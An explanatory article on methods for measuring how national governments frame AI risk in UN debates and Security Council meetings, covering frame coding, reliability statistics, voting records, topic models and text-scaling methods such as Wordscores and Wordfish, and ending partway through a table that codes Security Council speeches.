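# Measuring how national governments frame AI risk in international forums

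## What it means to measure how a government frames AI risk

National governments discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in the United Nations, at dedicated AI summits and in arms-control talks, but they do not all describe the same problem. Some delegates warn of mass casualties or of machines that nobody controls. Others talk about economic growth and health care, dependence on foreign suppliers, or who owns the computers. Researchers measure these differences using public records of speeches, votes, sponsorship of resolutions and signatures on declarations. The results bear on which states might join an agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and on what terms.

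Measuring how a government frames AI risk is harder than it looks, mostly because a country's "view" on AI can mean several different things. Researchers distinguish these meanings using terms borrowed mostly from research on news and international security.

### Frames and securitisation

The usual definition of a frame comes from *Framing* (1993), by the communication scholar Robert Entman. To frame something is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them stand out in a text, to promote one or more of four things: a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement and a remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters during the cold war picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned the rebels' atheism and aggression, and endorsed US support for the other side.

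A hypothetical delegate could perform all four framing functions for AI in two sentences: "A handful of companies have bought up the world's computing power, and that is unjust. The United Nations should build a shared facility." Few real speeches are this complete. Entman pointed out that one sentence may perform several of the four functions, that many sentences perform none, and that a frame in a given text need not include all four. Researchers therefore have to decide how many functions a text must perform to count as framing. *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* (2026) treats a single function as a sign of framing. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), which concerns news coverage, assesses each of a frame's four functions separately. Accepting a single function suits diplomatic speeches, where AI may get only a sentence or two, but it will sometimes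 credit a frame to a delegate who only hinted at it.

Framing also has a narrower meaning in psychology, where it refers to describing the same facts in different ways. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, 72% of subjects chose a disease programme that would save 200 of 600 people, but only 22% chose the same programme when the experimenters described it as letting 400 die. Governments talking about AI mostly use what researchers call emphasis framing, which means they draw attention to different facts. One government may speak about a shortage of computing power and another about loss of control, so two governments with very different frames may not disagree about anything.

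International relations scholars use "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat so serious that it justifies exceptional measures. Ole Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a chapter from the mid-1990s, argued that "security" is a speech act, like a promise or a bet. When representatives of the state call something a security problem, they claim a special right to do whatever it takes to stop it. Wæver developed the theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in a 1998 book that gave the audience a larger part. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, recounts that a speech now counted only as a "securitising move" until the relevant audience consented. McDonald thinks the theory is too narrow, because it concentrates on leaders' words at one moment and neglects images, bureaucratic routine and slow change. Even on the theory's own terms,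 a transcript can show that a delegate made a securitising move, but other evidence is needed to show whether the audience accepted it.

Securitisation and talk of catastrophe overlap, but either can occur without the other. A delegate who warns that advanced AI might kill millions, and then proposes a scientific panel, is not asking for exceptional measures. A minister who calls foreign chatbots a threat to the nation's survival and demands emergency powers is making a securitising move, even without mentioning mass death.

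### Topic, frame, position and preference

A topic is what a speaker mentions, and a frame is how the speaker presents it. Field, Kliger and colleagues (2018), in *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News*, studied both in more than 100,000 articles published in the newspaper *Izvestia* between 2003 and 2016. The share of articles mentioning the United States rose as Russia's economy weakened (the yearly correlation with Russian GDP was −0.83), which is a result about topics. A separate analysis of frames found that the coverage dwelt on American moral failings and on threats to the United States. Similarly, a rising count of the words "artificial intelligence" in a country's speeches shows only that its leaders mention the subject more, whether they are worried about extinction or opening a data centre.

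A speaker's frame does not determine their position, meaning what they support. Field and colleagues give the example of two politicians who both discuss immigration in economic terms, one saying that immigrants start companies and the other that they take jobs. Similarly, two delegates may warn in nearly the same words that autonomous weapons could start an uncontrollable war, and then one may ask for a treaty and the other for better testing. States can also share a position but frame it differently. One may back a resolution on AI training for officials because it wants growth, and another because it is tired of relying on foreign consultants.

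A preference is what a government actually wants. Researchers can't observe it directly, as Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017) stress in *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data*, so they have to infer it from behaviour, and governments behave strategically. The paper's example is US speeches about Iran. In 2012 President Obama told the General Assembly that the United States would do what it must to stop Iran getting a nuclear weapon. A year later, while the two countries were holding secret talks, he spoke of a peaceful resolution and a different relationship. The US goal of an Iran without nuclear weapons was the same in both speeches, but the bargaining had changed.

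Votes raise the same difficulty. Seabra and Mesquita (2022) note in *Beyond roll-call voting* that when two states vote differently, what the difference means depends on how much each cares about the subject and on who wrote the resolution. The field's two main kinds of score are therefore best treated as summaries of behaviour, and inferring a preference from either requires an argument. Text scaling places speakers on a line according to the words they use. An ideal point is a state's estimated position on a scale, inferred from its pattern of votes.

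### Rules for coding four frames

Researchers turn frames into data by assembling a corpus (a collection of texts for systematic analysis), extracting the passages about AI, and having people or software mark the frames in each passage, a step called coding. Four frames cover much of what governments say about AI, and each needs a rule that someone outside the project could use to identify it.

| Frame | Mark it when the speaker presents | Do not mark it merely because |
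|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | AI as a possible cause of mass harm or loss of human control | the words "risk", "safety" or "security" appear |
| Development | AI as a means to growth, public services or the Sustainable Development Goals | the speaker represents a developing country |
| Sovereignty | AI, or its international governance, as a source of foreign dependence, interference or control | the word "sovereign" appears |
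| Equity | AI as a problem of who gets the benefits, the computing power or a say in the rules | the speaker hopes AI will serve "all humanity" |

UN members agreed on the 17 Sustainable Development Goals in 2015. The development rule is close to one used in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of African national AI strategies. The study rates each strategy by how far it presents AI as a tool for economic transformation and public-sector development.

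Sovereignty needs more care because governments use the word loosely. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) separates four senses, which are roughly control over what crosses a border, authority at home, freedom from outside interference, and legal recognition by other states. It also cites the "Sovereign AI Compute Strategy", in which Canada justifies building domestic computing infrastructure as the way to stay competitive and independent. Under the rules above, the promise of competitiveness counts as development and the promise of independence counts as sovereignty, but the title alone counts as neither.

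Some invented sentences show where the rules come under strain.

"AI must not be the monopoly of a few" could be a claim about equity or sovereignty. It is about equity if the speaker means that rich countries or companies are keeping a benefit to themselves, and about sovereignty if the complaint is that the few can dictate to everyone else. Because the sentence mentions concentration but not foreign control, a reasonable default is to code it as equity and add sovereignty only if a neighbouring sentence mentions dependence or interference. This default is a convention, and a team with the opposite one would find more sovereignty talk in the same speeches.

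"No country should need another country's AI to run its hospitals" is coded as sovereignty alone because the speaker is objecting to dependence. A coder might be tempted to mark development because hospitals are a public service, but the speaker isn't praising what AI does for them.

The statement "While others hoard computing power, we will miss the Development Goals" frames AI risk in terms of both equity and development, so a coder who has to choose one will leave the other unrecorded.

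A speaker who says "We cannot accept safety rules written by the owners of the technology" is making a point about equity, because they object to having no say in the rules. A keyword search would classify the statement as risk because it contains the word "safety", even though the speaker doesn't warn of any harm.

"A machine must never decide who lives and who dies" is probably the hardest of the five sentences to classify. It concerns human control over a single strike, with no reference to mass harm. It would fit a broad reading of the catastrophic-risk frame, but not a narrow one limited to large-scale harm or AI that people can no longer control at all. Sentences like this are common in debates on autonomous weapons, so the choice of reading could change a country's overall score there, and a careful study would publish the result both ways.

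### Why salience is a distribution

A speech can contain several frames because speakers make several points, and because a single sentence can express two frames. Field and colleagues observe that most news articles also use a variety of frames. Asking whether a government uses a frame is therefore often uninformative. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* found a development framing in every strategy in its sample, so a yes-or-no score for that frame could not distinguish those countries.

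Frame salience, the share of a government's AI passages that use a given frame, is a better measure than whether the frame appears at all. Suppose a country has ten passages, of which eight use the development frame, four equity, two sovereignty and one catastrophic risk. The saliences are 80%, 40%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 150% because some passages use more than one frame. To compare the mix across countries, an analyst can divide each count by the total of 15, which gives 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. A second country with the same counts in reverse order, from one passage on development to eight on catastrophic risk, would use the same four frames but with very different emphasis.

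These shares are unreliable when the texts are short. A speech with two passages on AI can only score 0%, 50% or 100% on any frame, so a single sentence may account for a large swing from one year to the next.

Entman would have a more basic objection to using a topic's share of the text as a measure of salience. He used salience to mean how noticeable, meaningful or memorable something is to an audience, and he criticised coders who simply count messages. One sentence about human extinction in a long speech about growth will score low, though it may be the only thing anybody remembers. The share is useful for measuring how much a government chose to say about a topic, but it doesn't measure the effect on the audience.

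### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. For hand coding, the usual test is inter-coder agreement. Two people label the same passages independently, and the analyst calculates how often they match, correcting for chance. The correction matters because two careless coders who both write "development" most of the time will often agree.

Suppose two coders each give 100 passages one main frame. Coder A marks 50 as development, 30 as equity, 10 as sovereignty and 10 as catastrophic risk. Coder B marks 70, 10, 10 and 10. They agree on 80 passages. If both had labelled at random in those same proportions, they would both have picked development 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7), equity 3%, and each of the other two 1%, for a total of 40%. The standard score, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

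(0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.67

So the coders got two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With these totals, all 20 disputed passages must be ones that A called equity and B called development. By A's coding, equity is therefore three times as salient as it is by B's. If each passage is scored only on whether it is coded as equity, kappa drops to 0.41. A study that publishes only an overall kappa can hide this, and its argument may depend on the frame that was coded least reliably.

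A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to measure. A computer count of the word "safety" is perfectly reliable because it returns the same number every time, but it may still be a bad measure of concern about catastrophe. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps how concepts such as safety connect to other concepts in official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China. It describes American governance as largely managing harms in particular applications while leaving industry room to regulate itself. In China, security goals are tied to social stability, control of information and technological self-reliance. Equal counts of a word in American and Chinese documents would therefore not show that the two governments are equally concerned about the same thing.

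Rare frames may be especially hard to measure accurately. Field and colleagues checked their word lists against human labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and misses. On articles about immigration, the lists scored 0.80 for legal framing but only 0.31 for moral framing, which was uncommon there. On articles about same-sex marriage, where moral framing was much more common, the lists scored 0.65 for it. If few delegates talk about catastrophe, software may well measure that frame least accurately.

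### What governments leave on the record, and what it costs them

All 193 UN member states have one vote each in the General Assembly, and the Assembly's resolutions on international issues are recommendations. Much of the work happens in six Main Committees, which also include every member. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, so military AI goes there. The Second Committee handles economic and financial matters, including development. Committees send draft resolutions to the full Assembly (the plenary) for a final decision. The Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent members with a veto, and it can make decisions that bind every UN member.

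Most General Assembly resolutions never come to a vote, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. Members negotiate informally and then adopt the text by consensus, which leaves no record of each state's position. Consensus is weaker than unanimity. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to how the Assembly makes decisions, explains that a government may join a consensus despite considerable objections that would make it difficult to vote in favour. Seabra and Mesquita cite estimates that only 20–30% of resolutions go to a vote, and that disarmament resolutions do so three times as often as development resolutions. A study of AI based only on votes will therefore tend to overrepresent military issues, where states disagree more, relative to civilian ones.

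The UN publishes each state's yes, no or abstention only if a member requests a recorded vote beforehand. Otherwise it publishes just the totals. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022), in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*, add that delegations can declare afterwards that they meant to vote differently, but this doesn't change the official tally. Voting can have consequences for a state, since aid donors and allies are watching. A vote is also an imprecise measure of a state's position, because the state has to answer yes or no to somebody else's text. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on disarmament and development by 178 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. Dozens of the states that voted for it did not endorse one paragraph of its preamble. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that tracks these votes, lists the separate vote on that paragraph as 114 to 4, with 49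 abstentions.

A "no" vote can be just as hard to interpret. News Arena's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026), citing a Japanese outlet's count, reported that the United States opposed 90% of the resolutions that the General Assembly passed by vote that year, so an American vote against an AI resolution then may have had little to do with AI.

Sponsorship comes earlier in the process, when a state formally puts its name to a draft, often after helping to negotiate it. This ties the state's reputation to the wording. Seabra and Mesquita infer that a state that joins a draft early gives the issue high priority, and that a draft with few sponsors is closer to what those sponsors particularly want. They also warn that states sponsor drafts partly to build relationships. Some may support resolutions against the death penalty while keeping it at home.

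An explanation of vote is a short statement in which a state gives reasons for its vote. Giving one takes a few minutes and may lose the state some goodwill. These statements are unusually useful to researchers because they link a frame to a known position. A signature on a summit declaration also shows a position, but only on the final text as a whole. Such declarations usually create no legal obligation, so a state can sign without committing to much. Refusing may do more diplomatic harm if most of the other states present have signed. Declarations don't record abstentions, so a missing signature might mean that a state objected, did not attend or had not finished reviewing the text.

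Speeches give governments the most freedom. Every September, leaders and ministers address the UN General Assembly in its General Debate, and Baturo and colleagues argue that they face less outside pressure there than when they vote, because the speeches lead to no decision. A spokesperson for Germany's UN mission told them that these addresses are "the most sovereign thing that a country does" as a member. *Disunited Nations* (2018) discusses a case where disagreement between states was obvious in their General Debate speeches but much less so in their votes. The main constraint on a speech is time. A minister who spends two minutes of a fifteen-minute speech on AI has two fewer for debt, war or the climate, which is some reason to take the choice of words seriously.

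## Counting and scaling speeches in the UN General Debate

The General Debate is the closest thing researchers have to a yearly survey of governments. In 2025, 189 of the 193 member states spoke, according to UN figures. Speeches from before 1992 used to be hard to analyse because the UN stored them as poor scans of typewritten pages. Baturo and colleagues ran the scans through character-recognition software and published the UN General Debate Corpus in 2017, with 7,314 statements from 1970 to 2014. *Words to unite nations* (2024) extended it back to 1946 and forward to the present. The corpus now holds over 10,000 speeches from 202 countries, some of which no longer exist. Anyone can search the transcripts by country, topic, word or year on the University of Birmingham's *United Nations General Debate Corpus* website.

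The texts are all in English, and UN staff translated many of them, so differences in word choice between two governments partly reflect their translators' choices. The speeches have also become much shorter, falling from an average of 8,230 words across 70 countries in 1970 to 1,451 words across 193 speakers in 2014. The corpus now covers nearly every state, but with less text for each.

Baturo and colleagues value the speeches partly because governments choose their own subjects in them, whereas they can vote only on what reaches the agenda. In 2014, for example, Antigua and Barbuda used its speech to complain that the United States had ignored a trade ruling in its favour. They therefore treat how much attention a government gives a subject as a sign of how much the subject matters to it.

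### How many speeches mention AI

In closing the 2026 debate, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), Rahman added that this was more than had spoken about climate change or human rights. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) puts the total number of statements at 194, so about two-thirds mentioned AI. (Some speakers, such as the Holy See, are not member states.)

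Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* reports that DiploFoundation, a non-profit that trains diplomats, found mentions of AI in 39 speeches in the 2023 debate, the first after the launch of ChatGPT. That gives a rough series of 5 speeches in 2022, 39 in 2023 and 128 in 2026.

Comparable totals for 2024 and 2025 are harder to find. Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79* (2024) and its 2025 successor list what countries said on the opening day but don't count speeches. Crisis Group's *Sobre la paz y seguridad en la Asamblea General de la ONU* (2025) analysed 191 speeches from 2025, but it counted references to Palestine, Ukraine, Sudan and UN reform and noted only in passing that AI came up. The available counts therefore can't show whether mentions rose steadily or jumped in 2026. A keyword search of the full corpus, using the same rule for every year, could settle this fairly quickly.

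Diplo and Rahman also counted differently. Diplo used both software and human analysts, and its wider tally of digital subjects included the UN Secretary-General and the European Union, while Rahman counted delegations. Either tally may have given a passing mention the same weight as a long passage. Such differences could easily explain a gap of ten speeches, but probably not a gap of 89.

Counts are more informative when they also record how speakers describe an issue, which takes little extra work. Crisis Group found that 151 speakers mentioned Gaza or Palestine in 2025, and that 44 countries called the bloodshed there genocide. Of the 106 countries that mentioned the war in Ukraine, 51 did so without naming Russia. Using the word "genocide" makes a moral judgement, and naming Russia identifies a cause, so these tallies cover two of Entman's four framing functions. An equivalent for AI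 would be the number of speakers who warn of harm and name a company or country as responsible.

### From Netanyahu's machines to Nigeria's "paranoia"

In 2023 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, warned the Assembly of AI-driven wars and of a worse threat, that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans". Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said the main risks of frontier AI would come from misuse, misadventure or misalignment with human objectives. Malta's speaker complained of "deluded media headlines about the machines taking over" and described six pilot projects in areas from health care to traffic management.

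Israel and Britain used the catastrophic-risk frame and Malta the development frame, but the three speeches had more in common than these extracts suggest. Dowden also talked about crop yields and disease, and did not believe that governments could stop AI from advancing. All three countries wanted more international cooperation on AI.

Frames in the 2025 debate were sometimes harder to classify. Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA80* summarises Türkiye as saying that AI should not become a new tool of domination, which could be about equity or sovereignty. The United States promised an AI verification system to enforce the convention banning biological weapons. A coder who saw "AI" next to "biological weapons" might mark catastrophic risk, but the speaker presented AI as a way to prevent mass harm.

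At the 2026 debate, Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, speaking for President Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects this and other remarks from the debate. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem, which is a sovereignty frame. President Javier Milei of Argentina objected that government control over AI would let some people limit what everyone else can create. His objection doesn't fit any of the four frames well, because the threat he describes is a country's own government.

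President Donald Trump told the same session that whoever wins "superintelligence" is the winner, and he rejected any globalist scheme to regulate the industry, according to *联合国大会热议人工智能发展*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Gao and Liu, 2026). This also counts as sovereignty under the coding rules, since Trump presented international governance as interference. The United States and India would then share a frame, although the United States leads the AI industry and India was defending its right to build its own models.

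In 2023, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados connected AI with fake news and the survival of democracy, and said that few people were focusing on it because the climate was taking up all the attention. By 2026, more delegations were raising AI than climate change, and Mottley was framing AI as an equity issue, asking for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

These quotations are not enough to show that the debate as a whole moved away from talk of catastrophe between 2023 and 2026. The 2023 examples are among the most striking of that year, and Jahangir and Hendrix deliberately left out the Western AI powers and China. Measuring a change in the whole debate requires applying the same procedure to every speech.

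### Extracting the passages about AI

The procedure usually starts with a keyword search. The analyst lists terms such as "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" and "autonomous weapons", and software finds each sentence that contains one. It keeps a sentence or two on either side for context and merges overlapping passages. Someone then reads samples of the kept and rejected text to estimate how many kept passages are irrelevant and how many relevant ones the search missed.

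A search for "ai" that ignores capitals and word boundaries will also match "aid", "said" and "Ukraine", and a search for "intelligence" will return passages about spying. A list of keywords drawn up before 2026 might miss parts of Trump's speech that year, because he proposed renaming AI "superintelligence".

The amount of text kept around each keyword match can change how a speech is scored, as Netanyahu's 2023 speech shows. His sentence about machines controlling humans contains neither "AI" nor "artificial intelligence", so a search that keeps only matching sentences misses perhaps the starkest warning in that year's debate. Keeping one sentence on either side recovers it, because the sentence before mentions "AI-driven wars". But Netanyahu then asked the audience, in eight sentences, to imagine benefits such as longer lives, personalised education and boundless clean energy, and none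 of those sentences mentions AI or is next to one that does. The text kept with one sentence of context is therefore mostly about danger, even though sentences on benefits easily outnumber those on catastrophe in the full passage.

Running the extraction with several window sizes is a sensible way to check whether a country's frame shares depend on that choice. For long passages like Netanyahu's, a person probably needs to mark where the discussion of AI starts and stops.

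### What a structural topic model does

A topic model identifies topics from words that tend to occur together. It ignores word order and treats each speech as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a list of words with a probability for each. If a speech is 30% development and 70% war, about three in ten of its words should come from the development list. Given only the speeches, the software searches for the lists and mixtures that best account for their words. A structural topic model also uses facts about each speaker's country, known as covariates, and lets the expected mixture vary with them.

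Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017), in *What Drives the International Development Agenda?*, applied this method to speeches from 1970 to 2016. To choose the number of topics, they fitted models with between 3 and 50 topics and scored each model on semantic coherence (how often a topic's leading words appear in the same speeches) and exclusivity (how rare those words are in other topics). Because the two trade off, they fitted a line through the scores and picked the model furthest above it, which had 16 topics. They then named each topic after reading its most probable words.

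Two of the topics concerned development. One was economic, with words such as "trade", "debt" and "growth", while the other was closer to the Sustainable Development Goals, with words about climate, health, education and women. The researchers then related each topic's share of a speech to the country's income, population, aid receipts, level of democracy and experience of civil conflict, accounting for region and time.

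The poorest states talked about both topics more than other developing countries did, especially sustainable development. Talk of sustainable development fell as income per person rose, increased again from about $30,000, increased further at around $60,000 and dropped among the very richest states. States in civil conflict talked about it less, probably because they gave the time to security.

None of the 16 topics was about AI, which is unsurprising because the speeches ended in 2016. A model fitted to recent speeches might well produce an AI topic, but it would probably group Netanyahu's self-taught machines with Malta's traffic pilots, because both speakers use AI vocabulary. The topic would measure how much governments talk about AI, not how they frame it.

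Fitting the model only to extracted AI passages comes closer to measuring frames. One topic might then contain "divide", "access" and "capacity", and another "control", "weapons" and "safeguards". A person still has to decide what each group of words means, and the meaning is not always obvious. In the 16-topic model, the researchers identified a "Commonwealth" topic mainly from place names, and another topic consisted of words like "problem" and "solution".

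### Wordscores

Topic models estimate what a speech is about, whereas text scaling is meant to place the speaker on a line. Wordscores is the most popular scaling method in political science, judging by the citation count that Baturo and colleagues give. The analyst picks reference texts and fixes their positions in advance, which in the paper's example are +1 for the 2014 US speech and −1 for the Russian speech.

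Each word then gets a score according to how much more common it is in one reference text than in the other. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "freedom" makes up 6 of every 1,000 words in the American speech and 2 of every 1,000 in the Russian one. Someone who came across the word without knowing which of the two speeches it was from should give 75% to the American speech and 25% to the Russian. The word's score is

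0.75 × (+1) + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5

A third country's score is the average score of the scored words in its speech, counting each repeat. These averages tend to bunch near the middle because both sides use most of the same words. The software usually spreads them out, which can put some countries beyond +1 or −1.

The reference texts determine what the scale measures. An analyst interested in AI might assign Israel's 2023 speech +1 for catastrophic risk and Malta's −1. But Netanyahu's speech also covered Iran and a new Middle East, so the words "Iran" and "nuclear" would get high scores too. Another government's speech could then score near the catastrophic-risk end without mentioning AI.

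Trimming rare words could also remove the words that distinguish one AI frame from another. Baturo and colleagues kept only words that appeared at least five times and in at least three speeches, which is a reasonable way to remove noise when the subject is rivalry between the United States and Russia. In a study of AI, the same rule might drop Dowden's "misalignment" but would certainly keep "technology".

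### Wordfish, with three states and four words

Wordfish, which the political scientists Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch introduced in 2008, needs no reference texts. It assumes that the number of times state i uses word j varies randomly around an expected count, λ_ij, following a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts). The expected count depends on four quantities:

log λ_ij = α_i + ψ_j + β_j θ_i

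Here α_i accounts for the length of the state's speech, ψ_j accounts for how common the word is overall, θ_i is the state's position on the line, and β_j measures how strongly the word separates the two ends. Words with a positive β become more frequent towards the right of the line, and those with a negative β towards the left. A word with a β of zero gives no information about position.

Take three imaginary states, with A at θ = −1, B at 0 and C at +1. B's speech is twice as long as the others, so its α is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), while A and C have an α of 0. The four words have these values:

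| Word | ψ | β | Expected count, A | Expected count, B | Expected count, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| technology | 2.08 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| growth | 1.39 | −0.69 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| control | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| catastrophe | 0 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |

For state C and the word "control", the equation gives 0 + 1.39 + 0.69 × 1 = 2.08. The exponential of 2.08 is about 8, so C is expected to say "control" eight times. State B has the same expected count, but only because its speech is longer.

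The analyst has only the word counts, so the software must estimate the values for states and words from them. It starts with a guess, adjusts the states' values while holding the words' values fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The analyst has to set the centre and spread of the scale, and which end goes on the right is arbitrary.

The toy example shows why working backwards is possible. If the words' values are known, a state's position follows from how often it says "control" relative to "growth":

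θ_i = log(control count / growth count) / 1.39

Speech length cancels out because a longer speech raises both counts in proportion. A's ratio of 2/8 gives −1, B's ratio of 8/8 gives 0, and C's ratio of 8/2 gives +1. The full method does something similar with thousands of words at once.

Wordfish finds the line that best accounts for differences in vocabulary. Its equation has no term for AI or risk, so the analyst has to work out afterwards what the line represents.

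### Why whole speeches are too broad and AI passages too short

AI takes up very little of most General Debate speeches. Digital Watch found that all digital subjects together made up 2.51% of the text in 2023, an average of 36 words per speech if speeches were about as long as in 2014. Only about half the speakers raised a digital subject, so those who did gave such subjects roughly 75 words, or two to three sentences, and AI was only part of that.

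A scale built from whole speeches will therefore mostly reflect the 97% of the text that is not about AI. UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023) reported an analysis of that year's speeches in which the leading concerns were climate, development and peace. In 2025 a scale might largely separate speakers who dwelt on Gaza from those who dwelt on Ukraine. Two governments could then get similar scores because they agreed about a war, even if one feared losing control of AI and the other wanted more AI.

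Such scores can still have other uses. Baturo and colleagues used correspondence analysis, a related method that places each speech on several dimensions at once, to study agreements in which states promised not to surrender US citizens to the International Criminal Court. States whose speeches expressed more concern about security and terrorism were more likely to sign, though the researchers caution that this finding needs further analysis. A general concern with security could also affect how a government approaches AI, but that would need separate testing.

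Scaling only the AI passages would give unstable estimates because they contain so few words. In the toy example, a delegate who says "growth" once and "control" once has a position of 0. Saying "control" one more time moves the estimate to 0.5, halfway from B to C. If the delegate had used each word 20 times, one more "control" would move the estimate by less than 0.04. A delegate who says "control" once and never says "growth" has no finite position on these two words, because the best fit is infinitely far to the right.

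For a state near the middle of this scale, the standard error of its position is about 1.44 divided by the square root of the number of informative words. With eight such words, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +1, so the state could be anywhere between A and C. With 200, the interval would narrow to plus or minus 0.2. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the calculation assumes that each word is an independent draw, and speakers repeat words for effect, as Netanyahu did with "imagine".

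Even with enough words, the Wordfish scale might measure something other than risk. Jahangir and Hendrix report that in 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa both connected AI with their mineral resources. Words like "cobalt" and "minerals" are rare in other countries' AI passages, so Wordfish could easily place the mining countries at one end of the scale and cluster everyone else together.

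Pooling several years of a country's speeches gives more text but hides changes between years, which are often what the researcher wants to measure. Pooling by region hides differences between neighbouring countries. Scaling is better suited to disarmament speeches, which stay on one subject. When a speech has only a few sentences on AI, having people or a language model code the frames directly is usually more informative.

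### Reading a speech as a statement of intent

Even a perfect measure of framing would not show how far a government means what it says. Baturo and colleagues quote an older UN study's observation that states "present themselves exclusively in the guise in which they wish to be known". Sometimes a government does act on its speech. In 2002 President George W. Bush used the General Debate to set out the case for war in Iraq, and the invasion followed six months later. Prime Minister Tony Blair congratulated Bush in a private memo on a speech that set "exactly the right strategy". But Blair was praising the speech as a way of building support, and governments can use speeches for that purpose whatever they privately intend.

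The topic-model results give a more specific reason for caution. Baturo and colleagues found that the most autocratic states talked about sustainable development more than slightly less autocratic ones did, and suggested that they may do so to avoid discussing democracy and human rights. States that were repaying more in loans than they received in aid also raised development far more than others. Their speeches may be a better guide to what they need from richer countries than to what they plan to do.

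The same could be true of AI. If a poor country presents AI as a means of development, it may just be adding AI to a list of requests it makes every year. One check is to compare its AI passages with the rest of its speech. Suppose 60% of its AI passages use the development frame. If 60% of its other passages do too, the government is treating AI like everything else. If only 20% do, it probably sees something particular in AI.

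A speech also reflects the views of whoever is in office. In 2024 President Joe Biden told the Assembly that there may be "no greater test of our leadership than how we deal with AI" and warned of "profound risks", according to Just Security. Two years later Trump spoke about winning. Averaging the two speeches would produce an American position that neither president held.

Speeches are better evidence of intent when they contain something others can check. At the 2026 debate, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. This is more specific than the previous year's warning about domination, and Türkiye will have to take a position if anyone drafts a convention. Barbados's prime minister wanted every state to help shape the rules, and the country had agreed to host a meeting of the UN's scientific panel on AI that November. Hosting takes money and staff, so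 it is somewhat stronger evidence than the speech alone that Barbados wants a part in the process.

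## Who calls AI a security threat in the Security Council

A Security Council meeting on AI gives a coder much more text per government than the General Debate does, because each speaker talks about AI for several minutes instead of covering many world problems in a few pages. But far fewer governments speak, and they do so in a body whose job is to deal with threats to peace.

### The meetings, 2023 to 2026

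Britain convened the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. According to The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks*, the briefers were UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, who co-directs a Chinese-British centre on AI ethics. The United States held another briefing in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Greece, France and South Korea organised an informal meeting in April 2025, and South Korea convened a high-level open debate, in which non-members can also speak, on 24 September 2025.

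The Council discussed AI more often in 2026. On 2 September it held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. On 11 September AI came up at a counter-terrorism meeting, where members were due to adopt a statement after reportedly tense talks over its wording on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). France convened a ministerial briefing on 23 September, the first Council meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. A new informal expert group on technology first met on 18 November. On 24 November the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change, where Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for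 AI* (2026). Latvia presumably convened that debate, since the presidency rotates monthly in English alphabetical order and it was Latvia's turn.

### Coding eight speeches from September 2025

All 15 Council members and 11 other states spoke on 24 September 2025, before the chair suspended the meeting until the next day. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), the UN's web transcript of that first day, carries a warning that speech-recognition software produced it and that it is not an official record. Where delegates didn't speak English, it records an interpreter's words. The software misspelled the name of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as "Joshua Vencio". It also labelled the last speaker as Lithuanian, but the speaker cited a legal report prepared by Liechtenstein and almost certainly came from there. A program that scored countries from this file would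 credit Liechtenstein's views to Lithuania.

A published study should use the official verbatim record. For a first look at frames, the transcript is probably good enough, since a misheard name rarely changes what a passage is about. News summaries are a worse substitute. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, for example, leaves out Russia's speech, in which Russia warned of an existential risk.

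The table applies the four coding rules to the speeches of the five permanent members, South Korea, Pakistan and Sierra Leone. Neighbouring sentences that make the same point count as one passage. The first column uses the narrow reading of catastrophic risk, which leaves out demands for human control over individual strikes. General calls for "inclusive" or "equitable" governance don't count as equity unless the speaker mentions who is missing out.

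| Speaker | Catastrophic risk | Development | Sovereignty | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Russia | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
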